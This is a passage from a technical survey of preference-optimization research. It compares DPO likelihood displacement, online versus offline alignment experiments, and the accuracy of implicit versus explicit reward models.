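Responses from another source will often contain tokens that are unlikely under the policy, so offline DPO repeatedly lowers the probability of tokens like D. Ren and Sutherland tested for this effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 5,000 pairs. They tracked the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions, and random sentences. All of these eventually became less likely during DPO. Paraphrases of the chosen responses fell faster than the chosen responses themselves, so the probability was not simply moving to other wordings of the same answer.

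The log probability of the model's most likely next token did rise. Ren and Sutherland measured it at each position in the chosen response, and the sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. The model's predictions were becoming more concentrated on a single token, which need not belong to a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

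To test the mechanism, they also fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the rejected and the chosen responses before DPO, so that the rejected responses were no longer unlikely. This made the model slightly worse at first, but after four epochs of DPO its answers beat those of the ordinary pipeline 69% of the time with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The probability of the other tracked responses also fell more slowly. These results support the idea that lowering the probability of text that is already unlikely does harm, although the extra fine-tuning could also have helped in other ways.

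The proofs cover the downward push alone, but DPO also pushes the chosen response up. Where both responses share the same preceding text, as at their first token, the terms proportional to $p_i$ cancel exactly and there is no squeeze. Squeezing can arise only after the responses diverge. The single-token results of Razin and colleagues must therefore have another cause, which they explain in terms of token vectors. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as synonyms, but displacement is the observed fall and squeezing is one possible cause of it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes the two from each other and from a third pattern, in which responses that were already unlikely are suppressed most severely.

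The squeezing effect is a reason to prefer on-policy pairs, since a rejected response from the policy itself is usually fairly likely. Ren and Sutherland demonstrated this in a small classification model but left measurements of on-policy DPO to future work. The refusal experiment shows that some displacement would remain without this cause. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains on the policy's own samples, and describes a related "lazy likelihood displacement" there.

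### Newer measurements

Jian and colleagues similarly state as a theorem that when a DPO step lowers the probability of the chosen response, the lost probability goes mainly to the response that was most likely before the step. If only the rejected response's probability falls, the lost probability goes to the chosen response, the previously most likely response, or both.

The first part can't always hold, because in the single-token experiments the chosen token was the most likely one and its probability collapsed. The step formula for a third response also shows that a likely response gains only if its gradient aligns with $g_w - g_l$. When both members of the pair fall, the formula guarantees that the responses outside the pair gain in total, but it doesn't determine which ones gain.

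Their own test illustrates the second part. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and trained on five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the most likely answer, which was not a preferred one. Training made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted answer more likely. A check for likelihood displacement would have found nothing wrong, because the chosen responses didn't become less likely.

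Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback and tracked the log of the pair's combined probability, $\log(\pi(y_w\mid x) + \pi(y_l\mid x))$, which declined steadily under DPO. They take this as confirmation that probability moves to responses outside the training distribution. Since probabilities sum to one, the lost probability must have moved to responses outside the pair, but these could include good paraphrases of the chosen response as well as irrelevant text.

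In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) tracked individual responses while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in every later epoch. The low $\beta$ of 0.01 helps to explain why. At that value, a pair's log ratio has to grow by 460 before its loss falls to 0.01, so training keeps pushing on each pair for a long time.

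The figure does not generalize to other setups. With Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, 94% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch lost more in the second, but only 36% kept losing it through the fourth.

Pipano and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect large falls. They prove that the DPO loss can be derived equally well from a different objective, in which the KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as any in the data, every optimum of this objective cuts each response in the data to at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability. In the three-response example where only A and B are compared and C has a reward of 2, the optimum is about (0.068, 0.015, 0.917). The ratio of A to B is 4.53, as the DPO loss requires.

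This doesn't predict what training will do, because the ordinary RLHF optimum has the same ratio and is an equally good minimum. Several researchers have modified the loss to prevent displacement. Pipano and colleagues based their version on this result.

### What a falling log probability does not reveal

A whole response has such a low probability that a fall in it moves almost no probability mass. In the GPT-2 example, the average log probability fell from −247 to −308, which corresponds to a fall from about $10^{-107}$ to about $10^{-134}$, so the policy would almost never have written those exact words before or after training. The fall matters only as a sign of how training changes the text that the policy does write. If the responses were 100 tokens long, the typical probability of each token would have fallen from about 0.084 to 0.046. That is a substantial change, but it was measured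 on text that the policy did not write.

Ren and Sutherland's finding that the log probability of the most likely tokens rose has a similar limit. They measured it at each position in the chosen response, using whichever token was most likely there. The result shows that next-token predictions became more concentrated, but these tokens need not form a coherent response, and the policy might never generate the text that precedes them.

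Comparing outputs measures quality more directly. GPT-4 preferred summaries from Pipano and colleagues' DPO model to those from the untrained Llama model 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. By the end of the first epoch, many chosen summaries had already become much less likely, but quality was no worse than before training. Quality later fell as displacement continued, but training too long could have caused both, and the win rates don't show which kinds of summary replaced the better ones.

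Finding out where the probability goes requires sampling from the trained policy and judging the samples. Razin and colleagues could do this because refusals and compliant answers are easy to tell apart. They consider it difficult to describe in general which responses gain probability, and note that DPO's success at improving ordinary instruction-following suggests displacement is often benign there.

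## Experiments that train online and offline from the same preference data

A fair comparison of online and offline training has to start both runs from the same preference data, because an online run that also gets better labels may perform better due to the extra information. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) designed such a comparison at Google DeepMind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, and later studies have built on it.

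### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang and colleagues used a model in place of human raters so that they would know the true preferences exactly. For each of four public datasets, they trained a T5 language model with 11 billion parameters to predict the human labels. They then relabeled the training pairs with this model and treated its preferences as the truth for the rest of the experiment. The datasets were OpenAI's summarization comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chat Arena, where users judge chatbots side by side.

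Both arms started from the same reference policy, a T5 model with 770 million parameters, fine-tuned on both chosen and rejected responses. Both minimized the IPO loss. With the default $\beta = 0.1$, this loss has a target gap of 5 between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The offline arm trained directly on the relabeled pairs. The online arm first trained a proxy judge, also with 770 million parameters, on those same pairs. At each step, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 32 prompts, and the proxy judge picked the better one. The true judge never labeled these new responses, so the online arm's preference information came only from the pairs the offline arm used.

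Longer training or a weaker penalty takes a policy further from the reference, so comparing single checkpoints is arbitrary. Tang and colleagues therefore plotted each checkpoint's win rate as a function of its reverse KL from the reference policy. Each checkpoint competed on 2,048 prompts against a fixed policy that they had trained online with the true judge, and the same judge picked the winners.

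In both online and offline training, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell as the policies began to exploit errors in the proxy judge or quirks of the fixed dataset. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence. Its peak win rate was also higher on all four datasets, by a wide margin on summarization and helpfulness and a smaller one on the other two. The offline curves pooled runs with three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths, while online training used a single configuration, chosen partly through earlier tuning on summarization but not tuned on the other three datasets.

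The online arm still had two things the offline arm lacked, fresh responses and a separate proxy judge. The judge took both responses as input together, so it could represent preferences that no single score per response can express. An offline policy implies one score per response, so it cannot represent those preferences.

### Better pairs did not close the gap

To test whether poor data explained the weaker offline results, Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both responses to every prompt and had the true judge label them. Offline training on these pairs for 20,000 steps improved the reference policy only slightly, leaving it far worse than the policy that had written the data.

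Tang and colleagues consider this a failure of existing theory, which they read as predicting an improvement over the policy that wrote the data. The formula they quote promises less than that. If $\mu$ is the source of the pairs and $p(y \succ \mu \mid x)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response from $\mu$, the IPO optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{p(y \succ \mu \mid x)/\beta}$$

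Suppose $\mu$ is so strong that the reference policy's usual responses all have win rates near zero against it. The formula then barely changes their relative probabilities. A response as good as those of $\mu$ wins half the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ its probability relative to the usual responses rises by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$. If the reference policy writes such a response once in 100,000 attempts, the optimal policy writes one only about once in 700. A slight improvement therefore roughly matches the formula's prediction, even with full coverage.

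A weaker source separates the reference policy's responses better. If two responses beat $\mu$ 27% and 73% of the time, their relative odds shift by a factor of about 100. This fits the results of another experiment, which paired responses from the online run's policies after 800 and 4,000 steps, or from one of those policies and the reference policy. Offline training did better when at least one response in each pair came from the reference policy. A large difference in quality within the pair did not help if both responses came from elsewhere. The original dataset was also hard to improve on, and it too was close to the reference policy, which had been trained on both responses in every pair.

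### Good classifiers that write worse responses

Offline training teaches the policy to classify which response in a pair is preferred, so the policy might generate weak responses because it classifies poorly. The proxy judges did classify better, with training accuracies of about 70% to 90%, while the offline policies peaked at around 70%. The proxy judges were also more accurate than the policies on pairs from the online run, although their accuracy fell as the responses moved away from the original data.

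Classification accuracy did not predict the quality of a policy's responses. On the original pairs, offline policies reached 60% to 70% accuracy and online policies stayed slightly below 50%, yet the online policies generated better responses. Among the offline checkpoints, accuracy and win rate had little correlation. The probability of the chosen responses fell in every run, most steeply in offline training.

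None of the policies ranked its own samples significantly better than chance. The exact IPO optimum would rank them all correctly if preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model. All the runs, including the online ones, therefore ended far from the theoretical optimum.

### The same pairs in a different order

The study's best-known test concerns data coverage. A fixed dataset might lack the variety of an online run, which produces many responses from a changing series of policies. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run with the proxy judge's label, for a total of 128,000 pairs (32 per step for 4,000 steps).

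Training a fresh copy of the reference policy on these pairs in their original order should repeat the online run exactly, because it performs the same updates from the same starting point. Tang and colleagues tested this and found that training statistics matched to about 0.1%, though hardware caused small differences that grew over time. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them offline, leaving the prompts, responses, labels and loss unchanged.

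Shuffling removed most of the online advantage. On most datasets, policies trained on shuffled data were little better than those trained on the original offline pairs, even though Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates and penalties. On Chat Arena, however, they came much closer to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, so the pairs did not have to come from the exact current policy, but extensive shuffling lowered performance.

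The shuffled dataset also had the proxy judge's labels. Those labels were therefore not enough to reproduce the online result in this setup.

Two variations weaken the conclusion that the order of the data explains online training's advantage. In the first, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that raises the probability of the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on two of three datasets, but training on the shuffled online pairs matched online training. In the second, they kept IPO and the same proxy judge but increased the policy's size from 770 million to as many as 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, the gap between shuffled and online training shrank considerably, and faster than the gap between ordinary offline and online training.

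### Whether shuffling contradicts the coverage theorems

Tang and colleagues conclude that coverage alone cannot explain the gap, but in the theorems of Song and colleagues, the success of offline training depends on coverage. The two results seem to conflict, because the shuffled dataset contains responses from every stage of a successful online run, yet training on it doesn't produce a good policy.

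Coverage means different things in the shuffling experiment and in the theorems. In the experiment, two datasets have the same coverage if they contain the same prompts, responses and labels. In the theorems, coverage is a limit on how much more often a policy produces a response than the source of the data does, and global coverage requires such a limit for every possible policy.

The shuffled data cover the online run's final policy in this second sense. If the policy changed little over the last quarter of training, about a quarter of the pairs came from policies close to the final one, so no response is more than about four times as likely under the final policy as in the data. But offline training can lead to a policy that favors text the online run never produced, and no comparable limit holds for such a policy. The theorems therefore allow offline training to fail on the shuffled data.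 An online run that drifts toward new text will sample that text and get a label for it.

The loss that uses only chosen responses supports this reading. At its minimum, the model reproduces the distribution of chosen responses in the data, which leaves no probability for unseen text. The IPO loss fixes only the ratio within each pair. Shuffled data were sufficient for the chosen-only loss but usually not for IPO.

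The results of Kim and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the experiment. In their analysis, good policies have good coverage. Many of the shuffled pairs come from such policies, so fitting these pairs exactly should work well, whatever order they are in. At least one of the assumptions must fail for the T5 models.

One possible explanation is that the policy cannot represent the optimum, as the theory assumes it can. A policy with limited capacity may be unable to fit early and late responses at once. Online training lets it concentrate on the responses it currently generates, as in the earlier example with a restricted policy. This would also explain why larger policies lost less from shuffling. Another possible explanation is incomplete optimization, which the policies' failure to rank their own samples suggests.

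IPO complicates the comparison because its optimum depends on the source of the pairs. The online run samples pairs from the current policy, so its optimum shifts during training, while the shuffled run uses pairs from a fixed mixture of all the earlier policies. Even with perfect optimization, the two runs would generally reach different policies. DPO's optimum would not depend on the source of the pairs if preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, the data had full coverage, and the policy was unrestricted.

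*Ultra-DPO* (2026) uses a third meaning of coverage, the set of responses observed for each prompt. As on-policy samples accumulate, this set grows to include everything the policy can write, and the difference between the implicit objectives of online DPO and RLHF disappears. This argument cannot explain the effect of shuffling, because the set is the same in any order. Training also cannot reach this limit in practice, because a language model gives some probability to every possible response. The paper notes that when a reward model provides the labels, online DPO is still affected by that model's errors on unfamiliar text.

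### PPO and DPO on dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on larger models, and here the two methods differed in more than the source of responses. Their first tests used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They treated the more helpful response as the chosen one if both responses in a pair were safe, and the safer response as the chosen one otherwise.

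The policies were versions of Llama-2-7B with two starting points. One was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and the other was also fine-tuned on the safe responses in SafeRLHF. Evaluation models that played no part in training measured safety and helpfulness, with helpfulness scored relative to the dataset developers' own model.

| Training | Starting model | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
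|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | Alpaca | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| PPO | Alpaca | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO | Alpaca + safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO, without pairs of two unsafe responses | Alpaca + safe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO, also without pairs of two safe responses | Alpaca + safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, one round | Alpaca + safe responses | 86.7% | −3.22 |
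| Iterated DPO, four rounds | Alpaca + safe responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | Alpaca + safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

PPO and iterated DPO both used a learned reward model, so their labels derived from the existing preference data. Iterated DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful. The last row is the fair comparison because it has the same starting model, and there helpfulness differs by more than seven points.

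Removing pairs in which both responses had the same safety label also made DPO safer, raising its safety rate from 71.8% to 95.8% without fresh responses. Much of DPO's safety problem on this dataset therefore came from which pairs it trained on. But this removed the labels that rewarded helpfulness, and DPO's helpfulness score fell. PPO's fell even further, to −8.04, after the same filtering.

The training procedures also differed. DPO ran for two epochs and PPO for five, and the best PPO checkpoint was selected on validation data. Iterated DPO replaced its reference policy every round, which weakens the penalty. PPO's reference policy also moved gradually toward the trained policy.

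On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, Xu and colleagues again trained PPO with a learned reward model and used an outside reward model to score each method's responses. DPO scored 0.611, iterated DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. PPO already scored 0.706 before they added larger batches and other improvements, so those changes explain little of its lead. Human raters preferred PPO's responses to DPO's by 45% to 29%, with the rest tied. They preferred PPO's to iterated DPO's by only 38% to 33%.

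The gap was largest on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and up to ten that passed the public tests were then run on the hidden tests. The fine-tuned starting model solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while DPO lowered it to 0% and iterated DPO to 3.2%. After one epoch of DPO, the model produced many meaningless code fragments.

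PPO and DPO did not have equal information in this comparison. PPO received true rewards from test cases run on every program it wrote. Offline DPO learned from the dataset's correct and incorrect programs, which were off-policy, so it got no feedback on the model's own attempts. PPO also trained for up to 16 epochs and DPO for one, although Xu and colleagues say they stopped DPO early because it was making the model worse. The 0% result shows that DPO can fail badly on off-policy code, but the comparison does not show how much of PPO's 22.4% came from online training.

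DPO made a 34-billion-parameter model worse at the introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, even with fresh samples and true labels. The starting model scored 38.6%, iterated DPO 34.2% and PPO 44.4%. When none of five sampled programs was correct, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, so many pairs may have been partly off-policy. PPO depended heavily on tuning, scoring 18.0% without the improvements. With a 7-billion-parameter model, even tuned PPO scored slightly below the starting model.

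### How often the sampling model needs new weights

Lanchantin and colleagues removed several of these differences by using the DPO loss throughout and varying how often the sampling model received the latest weights. In the offline arm, the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote all the responses, so the pairs were on-policy when training began.

On math problems, the answer-checking program gave every arm of the study true rewards. For open-ended chat, an outside reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and its scores for fresh samples were new labels. The study also included Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

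| Training | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 steps | 58.9 | 35.1 | – | – |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| DPO, new weights every step | 58.7 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
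| GRPO | 58.1 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

The first two columns give accuracy on math problems. The other two give scores on chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4, with the AlpacaEval scores corrected for length. When GPT-4o was the judge, the AlpacaEval scores were lower, but offline DPO still trailed fully online DPO, 38.3 to 60.1.

Offline DPO achieved slightly more than half of the online gain on Math500 and slightly less than half on AlpacaEval. On math, refreshing the weights every 100 steps worked as well as every step. On chat, refreshing every 10 steps was about as good as every step by most measures, but an interval of 100 made training unstable. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, so 100 steps made about three passes over them. The results are consistent with the finding that a little shuffling does no harm, but they do not establish one safe interval for all tasks.

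Part of the math gain may have come from a weaker penalty. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference policy along with the sampling model in the online and semi-online math runs, but kept the original reference for offline DPO. Without these updates, online training could collapse into very short answers. In the chat experiments, all the DPO runs used the same fixed reference policy and the same $\beta$, so a weaker penalty cannot explain the larger gap there.

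The chat gains from online training came with longer responses because the outside reward model gave longer responses higher scores, although checkpoint selection and the AlpacaEval score both corrected for length. Online training on chat alone also raised scores from the reward model and the chat judges while lowering Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

Reinforcement learning methods can be more sensitive to old samples. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math with true rewards. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse when they sampled 64 times as much data every 64 steps instead of sampling at every step. When they changed the loss and how the reference model was updated, it reached 59.3% test accuracy, the same as the online run.

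Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trace such losses to importance weights. A response's weight is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when it was sampled. Old samples produce a few very large weights, which dominate the update. If 63 samples have a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 50, the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is only about 5. Their method lowers the learning rate when this number falls and uses a baseline that reduces variance. Training stayed stable with samples up to 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) likewise reports an off-policy method that matches or beats GRPO on competition math and code. With suitable loss functions, training can keep most of the benefit of fresh samples without drawing new ones at every step.

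### Comparisons from 2026

The closest recent counterpart to the DeepMind experiment uses DPO instead of IPO. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogues. A larger reward model supplied the original labels and judged the results. For the iterated arm, they trained a separate preference model on the same labeled pairs and used it to label fresh responses over three rounds, so the new labels derived from the original ones. This arm beat offline DPO at both sizes, with the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size. They attribute part of the advantage to the separate preference model.

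*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO on protein structure prediction, giving both the same fixed budget of new labels, each an evaluation of one predicted structure. It measured quality by TM-score, which reaches 1 for a perfect match. With 100 evaluations, the two methods performed about equally. With 1,000, online DPO averaged 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. Since both had the same number of labels, the online advantage must have come from which structures were evaluated. The test covered one protein with five random seeds, and the policy was not a language model.

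Liu and colleagues also compared online and offline versions of DPO, GRPO and a related method on chat tasks, using equal numbers of training examples. The offline responses came from various other models, but the same outside reward model labeled both sets, so the online arm had new labels. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, online training achieved win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training. The offline pairs were off-policy from the start, unlike those in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, so the gap includes the effect of using responses from models poorly matched to the one being trained.

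Online training does not always beat offline training. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The offline pairs came from the models themselves, and the online methods used true rewards. At 0.5 billion parameters, offline DPO scored 34.0% and the best online method, a version of GRPO, scored 32.5%. At 1.5 billion, the scores were 49.1% and 58.0%. Two other versions of GRPO did worse than offline DPO at both sizes, and one fell almost to zero. The five methods compared on the harder MATH benchmark scored within 0.54 points of one another. Li ran no online methods at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the study cannot show whether the nine-point online advantage persists in larger models.

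In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, online DPO did worse than offline DPO although the same outside reward model scored both. Offline DPO rose about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while online DPO remained within 0.2 of the baseline and varied more. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy, trained on its own changing responses, exploits the reward model's biases. That is a real risk with any imperfect judge, but the flat, noisy curve could also mean that the online run was poorly tuned.

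Online training has an obvious advantage when a rule can detect a failure. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trained models to produce audio settings in a strict format. Models trained with offline DPO broke the format when $\beta$ was low, while those trained with GRPO followed it every time, even with no KL penalty. During GRPO training, every malformed output immediately received a true reward of −1, whereas a model trained offline could make the same error without ever receiving a label for it.

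## Experiments on whether the separate reward model explains the gap

Online training can outperform offline training even when a reward model trained on the offline pairs supplies every new label. This puzzles Swamy and colleagues, who argue from the data processing inequality that neither the reward model nor the sampling adds information about what people want. The advantage must therefore come from how each method uses the pairs.

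### Why the two routes should give the same policy

The theorem of Swamy and colleagues that DPO and two-stage RLHF share the same optima has a short proof. The reward model and the policy's implicit reward minimize the same loss on the same pairs. If they can express the same set of functions, they reach the same minimum, so with $\beta = 1$ the fitted reward is $\hat r = \log(\pi_{\text{DPO}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Putting this reward into the reinforcement learning objective gives

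$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{DPO}})$$

The right side is highest when $\pi = \pi_{\text{DPO}}$, so reinforcement learning returns the policy that DPO would have found directly.

If several policies minimize the loss, the proof applies to the set as a whole, so two training runs can still end at different policies within it. The theorem also assumes exact optimization, but with only one label per pair, a flexible model never reaches a minimum, and the outcome depends on when training stops.

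Song and colleagues prove that RLHF needs weaker coverage than DPO. Their result does not contradict this theorem, because they limit the size of the reward model's scores but not of DPO's implicit reward, so the reward model and the implicit reward can't express the same functions.

### A gap with the same data, loss and starting point

Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on Reddit summarization with Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used the DPO loss in every run so that a change of optimizer could not explain the results. The policies and the reward models started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and trained on the same 92,900 preference pairs. In the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked became a new pair. The policy generated all the summaries before it was trained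 on any of them, so each online run was a single round of iterated DPO.

GPT-4o judged the results on 600 held-out posts. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed roughly constant when both trained on smaller fractions of the data. With 600 posts, the standard error of one win rate is about 2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. An offline round followed by an online one beat two offline epochs, which took the same number of steps, so extra training doesn't explain the gap either.

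They also checked that the online policy was not merely exploiting GPT-4o's biases. They computed an objective that combines the likelihood of the preference data with a reverse KL penalty, and the online round improved that as well. Offline DPO is meant to optimize a very similar objective, so the offline run had apparently stopped short of the optimum that the theorem assumes it reaches.

Bounded rewards cannot explain this gap, because online DPO used only the reward model's ranking of the 25 summaries. Compressing its scores into a narrow range without changing their order would have produced the same pairs.

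The online and offline runs differed in more than their responses. The policy sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favors its most likely words, and the online loss rescaled the logits to match. When an online round started from the offline DPO policy, that policy also became the new reference, which let training move further from the original fine-tuned model.

### Tests of rival explanations

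Song and colleagues attribute the gap to DPO's weak control over responses outside its data. Swamy and colleagues agree that this contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap. They note that adding a reverse KL penalty to DPO does not fully close the gap, that SimPO, an offline method with no reference policy, performs well on several benchmarks, and that their own online and offline runs used the same regularizer. This last argument is weak because the DPO loss controls probability ratios only for the responses in its pairs. When the policy wrote those responses, as in the online runs, the same loss constrains text that the policy is likely to produce.

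Extra samples might also make the optimization easier without adding information, just as filling in more squares of a sudoku makes the rest easier to find even though the starting numbers already determine the solution. One test of this added prompts from the supervised fine-tuning data, which nearly tripled the online training set, but the win rate barely rose. The result counts against the idea that more machine-labeled pairs always help. However, all the added summaries came from the same starting policy, so the experiment doesn't test whether samples from an improved policy would help more.

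The gap may also arise because reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The original pairs came from many models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. On this dataset, online DPO from the fine-tuned model only matched offline DPO. But a round of online DPO from the offline DPO policy still improved that policy, which they count as evidence against this explanation.

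When the offline pairs already came from the starting policy, replacing them with machine-labeled pairs from that same policy brought no advantage. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from which model wrote the responses. The comparison is confounded, however, because the new labels came from GPT-4o, which also judged the final summaries.

### Judging as an easier task than writing

Swamy and colleagues favor a different explanation, based on the idea that for many tasks, recognizing a good answer is simpler than producing one. They call this a generation-verification gap. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to know the right direction at every junction.

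Language models face a similar difficulty because, as Shi and colleagues argued, a reward model scores a finished response while a policy has to choose each token according to what could follow it. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, the optimal probability of choosing token $a$ after the text $s$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a} e^{r(x,y)}$$

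Suppose the responses are two tokens long and the rewards are 2 for "aa", 0 for "ab", and 1 for both "ba" and "bb". The average reward is 1 whichever token comes first. But the sum of the exponentiated rewards is 8.39 for responses that begin with "a" and 5.44 for those that begin with "b", so the optimal policy starts with "a" 61% of the time.

Under standard learning theory, a reward model and a policy that can express the same functions need the same amount of data, even though the policy's task is harder. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that neural network training tends to find simple functions and needs fewer examples to learn them. When the true reward is simple, training produces a simple reward model that approximates it. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas offline DPO has to search among all policies.

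Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reinforcement learning step loses nothing, two-stage training returns the policy that best fits the pairs within this smaller set. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, they argue that the narrower search lets two-stage training succeed with less data.

One experiment suggests that summaries are easier to judge than to write. When reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the policy did about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

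### Tasks meant to remove the difference

If the explanation is correct, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where writing a response is no harder than judging one. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks.

The first experiment made the writing task easier by asking for two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. GPT-4o wrote and labeled the training pairs. Adding an online round to offline DPO raised the win rate by about one point at most.

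The second task was designed to make judging harder. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written summary. A judge would need the human summary for each post, and a model that had it could copy it. Online training did not improve the score. A second epoch of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy had not yet reached the maximum.

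Both results fit the proposal, but rival explanations predict them too. Lowering the limit from 53 tokens to 5 cuts the number of possible responses from about $10^{249}$ to $10^{23}$ for a vocabulary of 50,000, so it also reduces the problem of unseen responses. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model cannot infer the exact wording of a summary it has never seen, so its labels on fresh samples may have been inaccurate. Online training would then fail under any explanation that requires accurate labels.

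The test with smaller datasets is even less able to distinguish between the explanations. The proposal implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited data, because enough pairs would determine the policy directly, but the measured gap did not shrink as the data grew. Swamy and colleagues reply that the full dataset is probably still far too small, which is possible but makes the prediction hard to refute.

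### Accuracy of implicit and explicit rewards

A reward model can help online training only if it ranks new responses well. Swamy and colleagues compared three scorers on held-out human preferences: an explicit reward model, the log probabilities of a policy trained without a reference, and the implicit reward of an ordinary DPO policy. The explicit model did best and the DPO policy's implicit reward did worst. The order was the same when each scorer picked the best of many summaries from the fine-tuned and DPO policies. They caution that this result itself needs explaining, because there is no obvious reason for models with the same starting weights and training data to differ.

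Lin, Seto and colleagues, in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models on chat and summarization data, using Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On test pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons, which is close to a tie. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and its advantage averaged 3 percentage points, with a maximum of 7. For example, when they trained Gemma-2B on Anthropic's dialogues, both types scored 70.8% on held-out dialogues, but on other datasets the explicit model scored 64.1% and the implicit model 59.7%.

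On the newer benchmark *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a Llama-based DPO model scored 55.4, while the explicit reward models InternLM2-7B-Reward and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 61.9 and 70.0. The models were trained on different data, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the reward type.

### Why the implicit reward depends on exact words

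Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested whether implicit rewards are less accurate because correct answers are difficult to write. They proved that a policy can rank correct answers above incorrect ones without learning to produce them. A policy can give every correct answer an implicit reward at least $\delta$ higher than any incorrect one while multiplying the total probability of correct answers by at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For example, with $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, if the reference policy solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy can judge every answer correctly and still solve the problem only about twice in 100 million attempts.

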